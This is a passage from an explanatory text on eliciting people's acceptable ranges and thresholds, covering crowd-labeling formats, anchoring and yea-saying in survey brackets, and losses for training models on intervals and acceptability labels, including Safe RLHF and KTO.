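People can also mark several answers without giving a lower and upper limit. *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared eight answer formats with 1,960 crowd workers. The workers judged the emotion in 40 photographs of ambiguous facial expressions, using a five-point scale from negative to positive. Some gave one answer, some chose every plausible answer, some ranked the plausible answers, and some divided 100 tokens among the five options. In half of the formats, workers gave their own view, and in the other half they predicted what other workers would say.

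Chung and colleagues wanted to predict how a large group would answer while asking as few people as possible. For each photograph, they collected a single answer from each of 50 other workers and measured how closely the results from each format matched the distribution of those answers.

In the best format, workers selected every answer they thought others might choose. Six workers using it did better than ten who each gave a single answer, and took 21.4% less time in total, even though each worker took about 31% longer. When workers instead selected every answer they themselves found plausible, it took eight to beat the ten, and the total time was only 3.2% lower.

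Workers who gave finer answers by distributing tokens took longer than workers who just selected options, but were less accurate when each photograph had ten or more answers. They chose suitable options and ranked them about as well as everyone else, so the error was in how many tokens they gave each option. They typically put most of their tokens on one or two options, even for faces the larger group disagreed about. Soll and colleagues found a similar problem with commuting times.

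These results offer some support for asking people which values are acceptable without also asking for weights. They don't show that the saving would carry over to personal limits. Chung and colleagues expect their results to apply when answers vary because the material is ambiguous, and warn that predicting other people's answers may fail when views differ for personal reasons. If the controller asked Ben which temperatures other people would accept, he would describe what he thinks is normal, and the controller still wouldn't know Ben's own minimum.

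### Earlier tests of stars, sliders and comparisons

Researchers compared these formats before they became important for training language models. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 crowd workers to judge ten famous paintings in three ways. The workers gave each painting one to five stars, gave it any positive whole number, and compared all 45 pairs. They then saw the three rankings, without being told which method had produced each, and chose the one that best reflected their taste.

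Excluding ties, 243 workers chose the ranking based on comparisons, 107 chose the one based on stars, and 98 chose the one based on free numbers. Workers tended to favor the format they had used last, but comparisons were the most popular whatever order the formats came in. Free numbers took the most time per question, and many workers found it hard to choose and adjust their own scale.

This study comes closer to testing accuracy than most, because each worker judged their own results. But it gave comparisons an advantage, because scoring ten paintings on a five-star scale always produced ties.

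A later study, *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), shows why agreement and accuracy need separate checks. Ten workers judged how positive or negative each of 100 product reviews was, with a slider, with seven labeled options, or by clicking on a blank line. The researchers could compare these answers with an independent measure, the number of stars each reviewer had given. The table shows the results.

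| Format | Agreement between workers | Correlation with the reviewer's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Seven labeled options | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |

Workers agreed noticeably less when they clicked on a blank line, but those answers were almost as accurate. One likely reason is that individual workers' errors mostly cancel out across ten answers per review. Averaging works here because each review has one score to recover, which isn't true of Anna's and Ben's limits.

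### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

People can rank the same answers differently when they rate them than when they compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers written by a small language model, and independently collected comparisons of the same answers. They then used the ratings to work out a result for each pair, so that an answer rated 5 would beat one rated 4. In 500 comparisons by people, the two formats gave different results 58% of the time. The figure was 59% when an AI model was the judge.

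These conflicts include not only reversals but also cases where people gave both answers the same rating, such as a 6, and then preferred one in the comparison. Such ties were probably common, because about 80% of the ratings were above 4 and people gave many answers a perfect 7. People also saw the answers in conflicting pairs as closer in quality than those in consistent pairs.

Some conflict would have appeared even if the format made no difference, because people often disagree even when they answer the same kind of question. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie.

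The conflict seems to arise partly because people pay attention to different things when rating answers than when comparing them. In the examples the researchers examined, people gave higher ratings to very detailed answers but preferred the more accurate answer when comparing. If this is common, the two formats measure somewhat different things, and neither is just a noisier version of the other. Similarly, Ben might compare two temperatures by how cozy they feel but judge if one is acceptable by whether he needs a sweater.

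The format people used to judge answers also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the results, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people rated them instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A test that uses only comparisons could therefore make a system trained on thresholds look worse than its users would find it.

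### What low agreement means for a threshold

Five-point ratings and Goldilocks ranges differ from acceptable ranges, and none of the labeling experiments asked people for the lowest or highest value they would accept. The experiments are still relevant because naming a threshold requires an absolute judgment, and people who use a five-point scale differently may also differ over what "acceptable" means. But a threshold in degrees uses a familiar scale, and the experiment with ages suggests that familiarity matters a good deal.

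The larger difficulty is deciding whether low agreement is a fault. Narimanzadeh and colleagues distinguish two reasons why people might disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Raters may perceive different amounts of toxicity, or perceive the same amount but have different thresholds for calling it toxic. A comparison removes the second reason, because raters can say which of two comments is worse without applying a threshold.

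The researchers simulated 100 raters and 512 items to see how much this matters. In one version, three raters voted on each item and the majority decided its label. In the other, raters compared pairs of items, and the researchers calculated Elo scores from the comparisons and labeled every item scoring above zero as toxic. The more the raters' thresholds differed, the better comparisons did relative to voting.

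This result depends on treating the average person's view as the truth, so any difference in thresholds counts as an error. That can be reasonable for a website that needs one rule for everyone, but not for Anna and Ben, because the controller needs to learn their different thresholds. The labels from comparisons also rely on an assumption about where toxicity begins. Elo scores that start at zero always average zero, so the method would label the less pleasant comments toxic even if every comment in the batch were harmless.

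Asking people more than once helps to separate real differences from noise. Suppose the minimum temperatures of a building's occupants have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and each person's own answer varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between people is

2² / (2² + 0.5²) = 4 / 4.25 = 94%

Agreement between these occupants would be poor, but a single answer from any of them would still be a good guide to what that person will say next month. Agreement would be just as poor if the two figures were reversed, but the share would be 6%, and you could infer very little about a person from a single answer.

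Lasting differences can still come from the wording of the question. Anna may take "accept" to mean "put up with", while Ben takes it to mean "feel comfortable with". Both would then give stable answers to different questions. The park surveys may have had the same problem with "minimally acceptable" conditions.

Statistics that correct for chance can mislead as well when almost every outcome falls on the same side of the threshold. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people, is

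kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One approved all 200 and the other approved 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, which makes kappa 0. This doesn't show that the annotators were unreliable, because a single rejection gives almost no evidence of whether they would reject the same pairs. Researchers need enough cases close to a threshold to learn whether people agree on it.

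A good test of Ben's minimum would be to ask him for it twice, several weeks apart, with the same energy prices and explanation of "accept". It would also include some evenings with the temperature set just above and just below his answer, without telling him the setting.

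## How anchors and question order move the answers

A simple model of anchoring treats a person's answer as a weighted average of the true value and the anchor, such as a thermostat reading:

reported value = (1 − w) × true value + w × anchor

The weight w is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the person repeats the anchor. If Ben's true minimum is 20 °C, the anchor is 24 °C and w = 0.25, he reports 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 24 = 21 °C. A controller that used this answer as his minimum would rule out 20 °C, even though he finds it acceptable.

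Suppose Ben rates temperatures from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means acceptable. Without an anchor, he would give 17 °C a 4 and 21 °C an 8. If he first sees a sample rating of 10, the same w changes these to 5.5 and 8.5. A comparison would still correctly favor 21 °C, although the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 3, but 17 °C would now be wrongly classed as acceptable. A shared anchor therefore distorts threshold judgments more than comparisons, although the smaller gap makes it easier for random error to reverse a comparison.

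Ranges shrink in the same proportion. Anna accepts 16 to 23 °C, a width of 7 degrees. With an anchor of 20 °C and w = 0.25, she reports 17 to 22.25 °C, a width of 5.25 degrees. Any other anchor would give the same width with the same w.

The ranking of people by their answers is reliable only if everyone sees the same anchor and responds to it equally. If Anna's thermostat reads 24 °C and Ben's reads 10 °C, Anna reports a minimum acceptable temperature of 18 °C and Ben reports 17.5 °C, so Anna looks harder to please.

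The formula describes how strongly an anchor pulls an answer but doesn't explain why. Chapman and Johnson (1999) argue in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* that an anchor makes people think of things that fit it. In an experiment they cite, people judged whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below either 5 or 20 °C. Those who saw 5 then recognized words such as "snow" more quickly, while those who saw 20 were quicker with words such as "sun".

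An anchor can shift people's answers even when it is uninformative. In one demonstration, people turned the last three digits of their phone number into a year and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Higher numbers led to later estimates. Experience only partly protects against this effect, since real estate agents who had toured a house still gave valuations that followed its listing price.

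### Starting a survey at different amounts

Many people won't or can't tell an interviewer exactly how much they have in savings, so surveys use unfolding brackets, a series of questions that narrows the range. The interviewer might ask whether the amount is $2,000 or more, then ask about $5,000 after a yes or $1,000 after a no. If people knew the answers and gave them correctly, the starting amount wouldn't affect the result.

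Two large American surveys tested this by choosing the starting amount at random. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) began with people in their fifties and early sixties, and its sister survey, AHEAD, covered people aged 70 and over. *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly* (Hurd, McFadden and colleagues, 1998) reports the AHEAD experiment, which took place in 1995 with 4,855 participants. The table shows the median monthly spending of people who went straight to the brackets and the median balance of people who had savings.

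| Starting amount | Median monthly spending | Median savings |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $895 | Not used |
| $1,000 | $1,146 | $11,750 |
| $2,000 | $1,415 | $12,453 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 | $11,626 |
| $10,000 | Not used | $19,145 |
| $20,000 | Not used | $19,759 |
| $50,000 | Not used | $24,670 |
| $200,000 | Not used | $19,490 |

Median spending was 63% higher with the highest starting amount than with the lowest. Savings depended mainly on whether the starting amount was at least $10,000.

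The simple formula fails when the starting value is high. Raising the start from $500 to $2,000 increased median reported spending by $520, which implies a w of about 0.35. Raising it from $2,000 to $5,000 added only $40, for a w of about 0.01. Similarly, a start of $200,000 had less effect on reported savings than one of $50,000. In a comment published with the study by Hurd and colleagues, the economist James Smith suggested that people give less weight to an anchor that is far from what they already believe. He also considered these two questions a worst case because they were vague. One asked how much the household had spent "on everything in the past month", a figure few people keep track of.

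Anchors seem to have much less effect on people who have already settled on an answer. Hurd (1997), in *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*, analyzed a 1996 experiment in which 7,387 people placed the value of their home in brackets, starting from $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. In each household, the person who knew most about its finances had valued the home earlier in the interview. The starting amount had no consistent effect on these people's answers. Among the others, raising the starting amount from $100,000 to $150,000 raised the median value from about $92,000 to $100,000, which implies a w of about 0.16.

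When a survey changes its starting amount between rounds, the resulting shift in answers can look like a change in the people surveyed. Between its first two rounds, the HRS raised the starting amount for checking and savings accounts from $5,000 to $50,000. The median stayed at $5,000 among people who gave exact figures but doubled to $10,000 among those who answered in brackets. Keeping the starting amount fixed can also hide a real change. The starting amount for stocks stayed at $25,000, and the median rose by 44% among people who gave exact figures but by only 25% among those who answered in brackets. Hurd notes that these comparisons weren't randomized, and that different kinds of people may have declined to give figures in each round. A controller that asked Ben about his minimum every winter could make either mistake.

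### Separating anchoring from yea-saying

The spending figures could also reflect yea-saying, or acquiescence, which is some people's tendency to say yes whatever the question. AHEAD's interviewers asked whether spending was a given amount "or more". A mistaken yes to $2,000 puts a person in a higher bracket than a mistaken yes to $500, so higher starting amounts would produce higher answers.

van Soest and Hurd (2004), in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*, separated the two by looking only at the first bracket question. Under the weighted-average formula, anchoring can't change that answer. Somebody who spends $1,500 and hears "$2,000 or more?" might revise their estimate to $1,625, but the correct answer is still no. The revised estimate causes errors only from the second question onward, for example if the interviewer next asks about $1,600.

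Errors on the first question must therefore come from something else. Yea-saying always adds yeses. Random mistakes, which Hurd and colleagues had treated as a form of anchoring, push the split between yes and no toward half and half. At a low amount such as $500, where most people should say yes, random mistakes would add noes.

The experiment provided a benchmark for counting these errors. Three of its seven groups first heard an open question about their spending and got brackets only if they gave no figure. The other four went straight to the brackets. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the share who spent less than any given amount should have been the same in every group.

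| Amount | Share below it, open question first | Share below it, brackets only | Gap in percentage points | Gap expected from yea-saying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 17.8% | 17.0% | 1 | 2 |
| $1,000 | 49.0% | 41.7% | 7 | 6 |
| $2,000 | 79.4% | 70.1% | 9 | 10 |

Only people whose correct answer is no can make a yea-saying mistake. No was the correct answer for few people at $500 and for most at $2,000, so the gap should grow with the amount, and it did. When van Soest and Hurd fitted a model with both kinds of error, they estimated that 17% of people said yes regardless and that the rest made random mistakes 1.8% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a version with yea-saying alone, the estimate was 15% for people who handled their household's finances and 31% for the others, which suggests that people say yes more often when they are unsure.

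The 17% can't apply at every amount, however, because only 5.9% of people said yes when interviewers started at $5,000. The test didn't use this group's answers, because none of the groups with an open question had started at $5,000. A companion paper, *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* (2004), uses a model in which mistakes become less likely as the amount moves away from what a person really spends. It still finds that anchoring plays only a minor role in the first answer.

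Van Soest and Hurd set aside the later questions because they accepted earlier evidence that the first amount influences the answers, so these results don't show that those answers are unbiased. The test also assumes that people who answered the open question gave the right figure.

### Why the 1998 wealth data showed little bias

Juster, Cao and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data*, found less cause for concern about starting amounts. In 1998, the HRS randomly gave each household a low, middle or high starting amount for nine kinds of asset and for debts. The researchers studied people who hadn't given an exact figure, separating those who didn't know from those who refused. If starting amounts mattered, average reported wealth should have risen from the low group to the middle group and again from the middle to the high. Of the 40 comparisons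 they made, 24 showed a rise and 16 showed a fall. In a regression on all 11,723 answers, the starting amount had no significant effect.

One reason for the difference is the wording. By 1998 the interviewers were asking whether an amount was "less than" a figure, "more than" it, "or what", so respondents had no statement to agree with. If much of the shift in the 1995 spending data came from yea-saying, the tendency to agree with whatever is asked, the new wording would have removed that part of the shift.

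People also know more about their own assets than about their total monthly spending, and those who refuse to answer may know the exact figure. The two categories that did show an effect were both confusing. Respondents may not have known which accounts counted as checking or savings, or whether they had already subtracted a debt from an asset's value.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. Wealth varies so much between households that the regression explained only about 4% of the variation. Among people who didn't know what their real estate was worth, the average was about $168,000 with the low starting amount and $238,000 with the high one, which is 42% higher, yet the separate test for real estate found no significant effect. Juster and colleagues show that better wording and more familiar questions probably reduce the problem, but their data can't establish that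 it is small.

### Prices and the limits of a scale

Questions about willingness to pay are closer to Ben's case, because the highest price a person would pay is a threshold. Joseph Herriges and Jason Shogren applied the weighted-average formula to a survey about improving water quality and estimated w at 0.36, according to van Soest and Hurd. With that weight, a person whose true limit is $50 would answer the next question as if the limit were $41 after first hearing $25, or $104 after first hearing $200. The plausible range for w is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.6.

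Suggested prices seem to distort answers mostly when they are high. Green and co-authors found that more people accept a high price when an interviewer suggests it than would name that price themselves. They attributed this to anchoring, but van Soest and Hurd point out that yea-saying could also explain it, since the gap appears only at high prices. They cite a survey about improving wetlands in which Barbara Kanninen estimated that 20% of people said yes at any price. But in a study that asked students what they would pay for a particular book, open and yes-or-no questions gave similar results, perhaps because students know roughly what books cost.

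An anchor can also shift answers to one question but not to a closely related one. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked Toronto residents whether they would pay a set amount, either $25 or $200, to clean up lakes and protect the fish. The amount influenced their estimates of what an average resident would contribute, but not their estimates of how many residents would pay $100. Chapman and Johnson suggest that the first estimate was more similar to the original question.

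A response scale can act as an anchor even when nobody suggests a number. Hurd mentions this effect for range cards, which are printed lists of brackets that a person picks from. People tend to choose from the middle of the card, so changing its lowest and highest values changes the answers. If Ben's form ran from 10 to 22 °C, its midpoint would be 16, and with w = 0.25 his minimum of 20 would become 19. If the form ran from 16 to 28 °C, its midpoint would be 22, and his minimum would become 20.5.

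Chapman and Johnson cite the survey researchers Seymour Sudman, Norman Bradburn and Norbert Schwarz for the idea that people often work out an answer when asked, rather than retrieving one from memory. They could reasonably assume that the middle of the scale is normal and place themselves relative to it. If Ben has lived with a thermostat for years, the effect should be weaker for him than for someone who has never thought about degrees.

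### Comparisons can move too

Comparisons avoid a shared numerical anchor, but the answers still depend on which features people attend to. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether an interface can change what people attend to. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had already learned the scoring rules: each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50 and ended the game.

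People can reasonably judge such a path by its partial return, which is the sum of the points earned along it, or by its regret, which is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose one path takes three steps away from the destination and collects two coins, while another takes three steps toward it and collects none. The first path has the higher partial return, at −1 compared with −3. But it also leaves the vehicle six steps farther from the destination, and those extra steps will lose more points than the coins earned, so the second path has lower regret.

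The researchers tried to move people toward one standard or the other in three ways, with a control group for each:

- They displayed each path's points or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number. Both displays moved people's choices toward the displayed measure. About 40 people saw each version.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two measures, with ten people in each group. This also worked for both measures.
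- They changed only the question. The neutral version asked which path people preferred, and the others asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". The first of these produced a small but statistically significant shift toward partial return. The second had no significant effect. Each group had nine people.

Training carried over less reliably to a new game. People who had learned to add up points kept doing so, but those who had learned to calculate regret showed no significant shift. The researchers suspect the harder calculation tired them out. In another version of the delivery game that involved chance, neither new wording significantly moved people toward the intended standard, and one moved them toward a different one.

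Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so these shifts reflect changes in how people turned the rules into a choice and aren't evidence that people came to want something different. Unlike a shared anchor in the simple formula, such changes can reverse a comparison. The displayed numbers had a clear effect, but they wouldn't be available in real training because the system doesn't yet know the person's reward function. The evidence on wording alone is limited because each group had so few people.

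Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this influence as useful. A learning algorithm has to assume a rule connecting people's goals to their choices, and it should learn better if people follow that rule. In most of their experiments, the algorithm learned a good reward function more often from the influenced choices. But it learned poorly from the choices of people who had learned to add up points in the original game, even though they followed the rule closely.

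### What reduces the effect

Randomizing the starting point doesn't protect any single answer, but it reveals the size of the pull. Suppose a controller asks half of a building's occupants about their minimum starting from 18 °C and half starting from 24, and the average answers are 19.5 and 21 °C. A 6-degree difference in the anchor moved the answers by 1.5 degrees, so w is 0.25. The average without an anchor is then

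(19.5 − 0.25 × 18) / 0.75 = 20 °C

and the second group gives the same result. Hurd and colleagues recommend this approach for every survey that uses brackets. Their own correction used a different model, with a possible error at each question, and it fitted the spending data far better than a model without errors. The correction is less dependable for one person, because w varies. The controller could ask Ben twice from different starting points and solve for his own w, provided he doesn't simply remember his first answer.

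Smith proposed choosing random starting points close to what each person is likely to say, which should make the answers more precise. The starting points still need to vary, because a controller that always started from its own prediction would pull Ben's answers toward that prediction and might then count them as evidence that the prediction was right.

Asking an open question first avoids suggesting a number. The best evidence for this approach is Hurd's finding that the brackets did not shift the answers of people who had already valued their home. These people also knew more about the household's finances, so the early question may not fully explain the result. In the AHEAD experiment, some people declined the open question and then answered brackets. Their median rose from $861 to $1,061 as the starting amount went from $500 to $2,000, a smaller increase than among people who went straight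 to the brackets. However, the people who declined the open question were a self-selected group and may have differed in other ways.

Open questions avoid the interviewer's anchor, but they get fewer complete answers, and those answers can still be wrong. In the AHEAD experiment, only 64% of people asked an open question about their spending gave a usable figure. Follow-up brackets raised the share with a complete answer to 84%, still below the 93.5% among people given only brackets. The open answers were also probably too low. Their median was $1,000, while a separate government survey that recorded spending in detail had a median of $1,224 for people of the same age.

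Yea-saying is easier to deal with. In the 1996 housing experiment, asking whether a home was worth a stated amount "or more" reduced the share of people whose valuation fell below any given value by about 6 percentage points, compared with asking whether it was worth less or more than that amount. A controller should therefore ask Ben whether his minimum is above or below 19 °C, rather than whether 19 would be all right.

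When an anchor is unavoidable, designers can ask people to think about how their case differs from it. Across several experiments, Chapman and Johnson found that this prompt reduced anchoring, while asking people to think about similarities made no difference. Ben, for example, could consider why his living room might need a different temperature from the one on the thermostat. Shared examples like those in Goldilocks are deliberate anchors, so a designer who uses them to make answers more consistent has to check that they don't also move the threshold. ICERANGE does the opposite, keeping the price in a sealed envelope until the buyer has answered.

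Asking for each end of a range separately is the least tested of these remedies. Soll and Klayman found that it reduced overconfidence in uncertainty intervals, which doesn't show that it reduces anchoring. Asking separately could even introduce an anchor, because the first limit is fresh in a person's mind when they name the second. If Anna gives her maximum of 23 °C first, a w of 0.25 would raise her stated minimum from 16 to 17.75 °C. Asking half the occupants for the minimum first and half for the maximum first would show whether this happens. Separating the two questions in the conversation might weaken the effect.

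## Fitting a model to threshold and range answers

To train a system on people's answers, a developer needs a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's output fits an answer. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss. Suppose somebody accepts 19 to 22 °C, and a controller has to predict a suitable temperature. A prediction of 20 has a loss of 0 because it is inside the range, and a prediction of 23 has a loss of 1 because it is one degree outside.

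The other kinds of answer also have losses. In the table, r is the score a model gives an outcome, x is the temperature a model predicts, and w is a weight the developer chooses.

| Answer | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: 21 °C is better than 17 °C | ln(1 + e^(−(r(21) − r(17)))) | 0.13 if the scores are 0 and −2 |
| Yes-or-no label: 17 °C is acceptable | ln(1 + e^(−r(17))) | 2.13 if the score is −2 |
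| Threshold: at least 20 °C | max(0, 20 − x) | 1 at 19 °C |
| Range: 19 to 22 °C | max(0, 19 − x, x − 22) | 1 at 23 °C |
| Constraint: 19 to 22 °C and at most €4 a day | Range loss + w × max(0, cost − 4) | 1 at 20 °C for €5, if w is 1 |

The losses for comparisons and labels train a model to score outcomes, while the losses for thresholds, ranges and constraints train it to predict an outcome within the limits. As in goal programming, the weight w sets how many degrees outside a limit count as much as one euro outside a limit. It has no effect when a prediction meets every limit.

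### Training on intervals

The range loss is an example of what Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, call a projection loss. It measures the distance from a prediction to the nearest value in the interval:

loss = the smallest value of |prediction − y| for any y from the lower to the upper limit

The method is meant for uncertainty intervals, where the model should recover the true value within each interval. A prediction of 19 has no projection loss on an interval from 19 to 22, but it is wrong by 3 if the true value is 22.

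Pukdee and colleagues show that a model whose predictions change smoothly can estimate the true value more precisely than each interval does alone. Suppose the true value changes by at most 0.25 degrees for each degree of change outdoors. One answer gives an interval of 19 to 22 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and another gives 21 to 24 °C when it is 4 °C outside. The two true values can differ by at most 1 degree, so the second answer places the first value between 20 and 25 °C. Combined with the first answer, this narrows the first value to between 20 and 22 °C.

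The main guarantee is that, with high probability, the model's average error is no larger than the average width of the narrowed intervals plus terms that shrink toward zero as the data grow. This assumes that some model of the chosen kind matches the truth exactly. Without that assumption, the bound also includes the error of the best available model and a further penalty that more data can't remove. An earlier analysis by Xin Cheng and colleagues required that repeated intervals for the same case have only the true value in common. That condition fails even in simple cases, such as when every interval extends one degree either side of the truth.

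Acceptable ranges make the problem easier because any prediction inside the range is correct, so only the distance outside it matters. The paper gives a simpler bound on this distance for new cases, equal to the average projection loss on the training data plus a margin. For many kinds of model, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers halves it. The bound holds only if the new cases resemble the training cases.

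The paper also studies a more cautious loss, the distance from the prediction to the farthest value in the interval. For absolute errors, minimizing this loss is the same as training on the midpoints. On an interval from 19 to 22, a prediction of 20.5 has a loss of 1.5 and a prediction of 19 has a loss of 3. This loss makes sense if the true value is probably near the middle. With an acceptable range, though, it would teach the model a preference for 20.5 °C that the person never expressed.

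Pukdee and colleagues replaced the exact values in existing datasets with intervals. When the intervals varied randomly in width and position, the projection loss was among the best methods. Training on midpoints did best when the true value was near the center of the interval. On 18 further datasets, they compared ordinary neural networks with networks whose smoothness they controlled. The smoother networks were significantly better on 14, and on one dataset their average error was 0.54, compared with 1.46 for the ordinary networks. On another they were clearly worse, at 29.8 compared with 25.1, because a model can be too smooth to fit the data. None of the intervals came from people, so the results don't show how well the method works with anchored or careless answers.

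### How yes-or-no labels set the zero point

Comparisons alone determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes. Yes-or-no labels fix that constant because their loss depends on the score itself. A score of 2 means an 88% chance that a person accepts the answer, and a score of −2 means a 12% chance. If we added 100 to every score, the model would predict that people accept every answer, and the first few rejections would contradict that prediction.

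The "reject all" option proposed by Rho and Lee does the same within a comparison. If a labeler sees answers A and B, the probability of choosing A is

e^(r(A)) / (1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. With scores of 2 and 1, labelers choose A 67% of the time, choose B 24% of the time and reject both 9% of the time. With scores of −1 and −2, they reject both 67% of the time. Among the labelers who do choose an answer, 73% pick A in either case, so an ordinary comparison couldn't tell the two situations apart.

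Preparing the data can easily shift the zero point. Developers often duplicate examples of a rare label to balance a dataset. Suppose labelers reject everything in 10% of cases, and a developer copies those cases until they make up half the data. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score then falls by about 2.2, so an answer that should score 1 would appear unacceptable.

Even an undamaged zero point becomes less reliable when a system picks the best of many answers, because the highest-scoring answer is often one the model overrates. Rho and Lee therefore raised the passing score as the number of answers grew, to 0.60 after 16 answers and 0.75 after 32. On 1,000 prompts, this cut the unacceptable answers that passed from 210 to 63, while average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. The test used a very small language model that wrote movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place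 of the labelers.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete example of training on both comparisons and acceptability labels. Its goal was a language model that was helpful without being harmful. These aims can conflict. A detailed reply to a question about how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, in the narrow sense of following the request, but also more harmful. A labeler who has to choose one overall winner must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

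Crowdworkers therefore marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

A higher cost C means a more harmful answer. For a pair in which people judged A more harmful than B, the loss is

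ln(1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B)))) + ln(1 + e^(−s(A)C(A))) + ln(1 + e^(−s(B)C(B)))

where s is +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss, and the other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues describe each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that is exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

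Suppose the model gives A a cost of 3 and B a cost of 1. If people labeled both unsafe, the total loss is 0.49. If they labeled both safe, it is 4.49, and lowering both costs by 4, to −1 and −3, reduces it to 0.49. The comparison term is 0.13 in all three cases, so only the labels determine where zero falls.

The final training step made the language model more helpful while limiting its average cost. The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and repeated the whole process three times, adding new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful than the original.

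Labelers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). The cost model matched people's safety labels 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the round, and their harmlessness rankings 74% to 76% of the time. The label and ranking figures aren't directly comparable, because many safety labels concern obvious cases, while a ranking can involve two very similar answers.

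The cost model seems to have needed both safety labels and rankings. When the researchers replaced it with a classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe answers, harmlessness improved much less. Rankings show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so training can make progress before any answer becomes safe. The researchers also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged that none of them balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as Safe RLHF.

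Later work has kept the separation between helpfulness and harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides a larger collection of such judgments, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) still defines an answer as safe if its cost is zero or less. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test on prompts held back from training. Their method releases a model only if

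average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ 0

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on the confidence required. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. If the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4, the model fails with 1,000 test answers, because the total is 0.06, but passes with 4,000, when it is −0.02.

In 30 trials with a small model, the method never released a model that broke the limit. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, the method beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness 46% of the time and lost 29% of the time. However, Chittepu and colleagues removed the safety labels from the cost model's loss, leaving only comparisons. Comparisons don't determine where zero is, so a cost below zero doesn't mean that people would call the answer safe. The test's guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, not whether people would find the answers acceptable.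 The Safe RLHF model they tested against used the same cost model, so the results don't show how the new method compares with the original Safe RLHF.

### Training on single outputs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, uses yes-or-no labels without building a reward model or a cost model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start with single outputs that people have marked desirable or undesirable and adjust the language model directly. For each output, they calculate

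r = ln(current probability of the output / original probability)

and compare it with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point. With the default weights, the loss is

1 / (1 + e^(β(r − z))) for a desirable output
1 / (1 + e^(β(z − r))) for an undesirable output

where β controls how quickly the loss levels off. At the start, r and z are both 0 and every output has a loss of 0.5. If training makes a desirable output 20 times as likely, r rises to about 3. But if z has also risen to 3, the loss is still 0.5. The model makes progress only by raising desirable outputs more than its general drift.

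KTO's reference point therefore moves during training, whereas the zero point in Safe RLHF is supposed to stay at the boundary of what people accept. KTO also makes acceptable answers more common without producing a separate score that a system could use to recognize them or to reject all of its candidate answers.

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs, in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one output for each prompt, which removed 72% of the data, KTO still did about as well as DPO had with complete pairs. KTO can also learn from very unbalanced data if the rarer label gets more weight.

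The researchers made most of these labels from existing comparisons, not from people's judgments of acceptability. They marked every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable, and acknowledged that this was naive. If Anna chose 21 °C over 17 °C, this rule would mark 17 °C as undesirable even though she accepts it. The experiments show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but they don't show that real acceptability labels would work better than comparisons.

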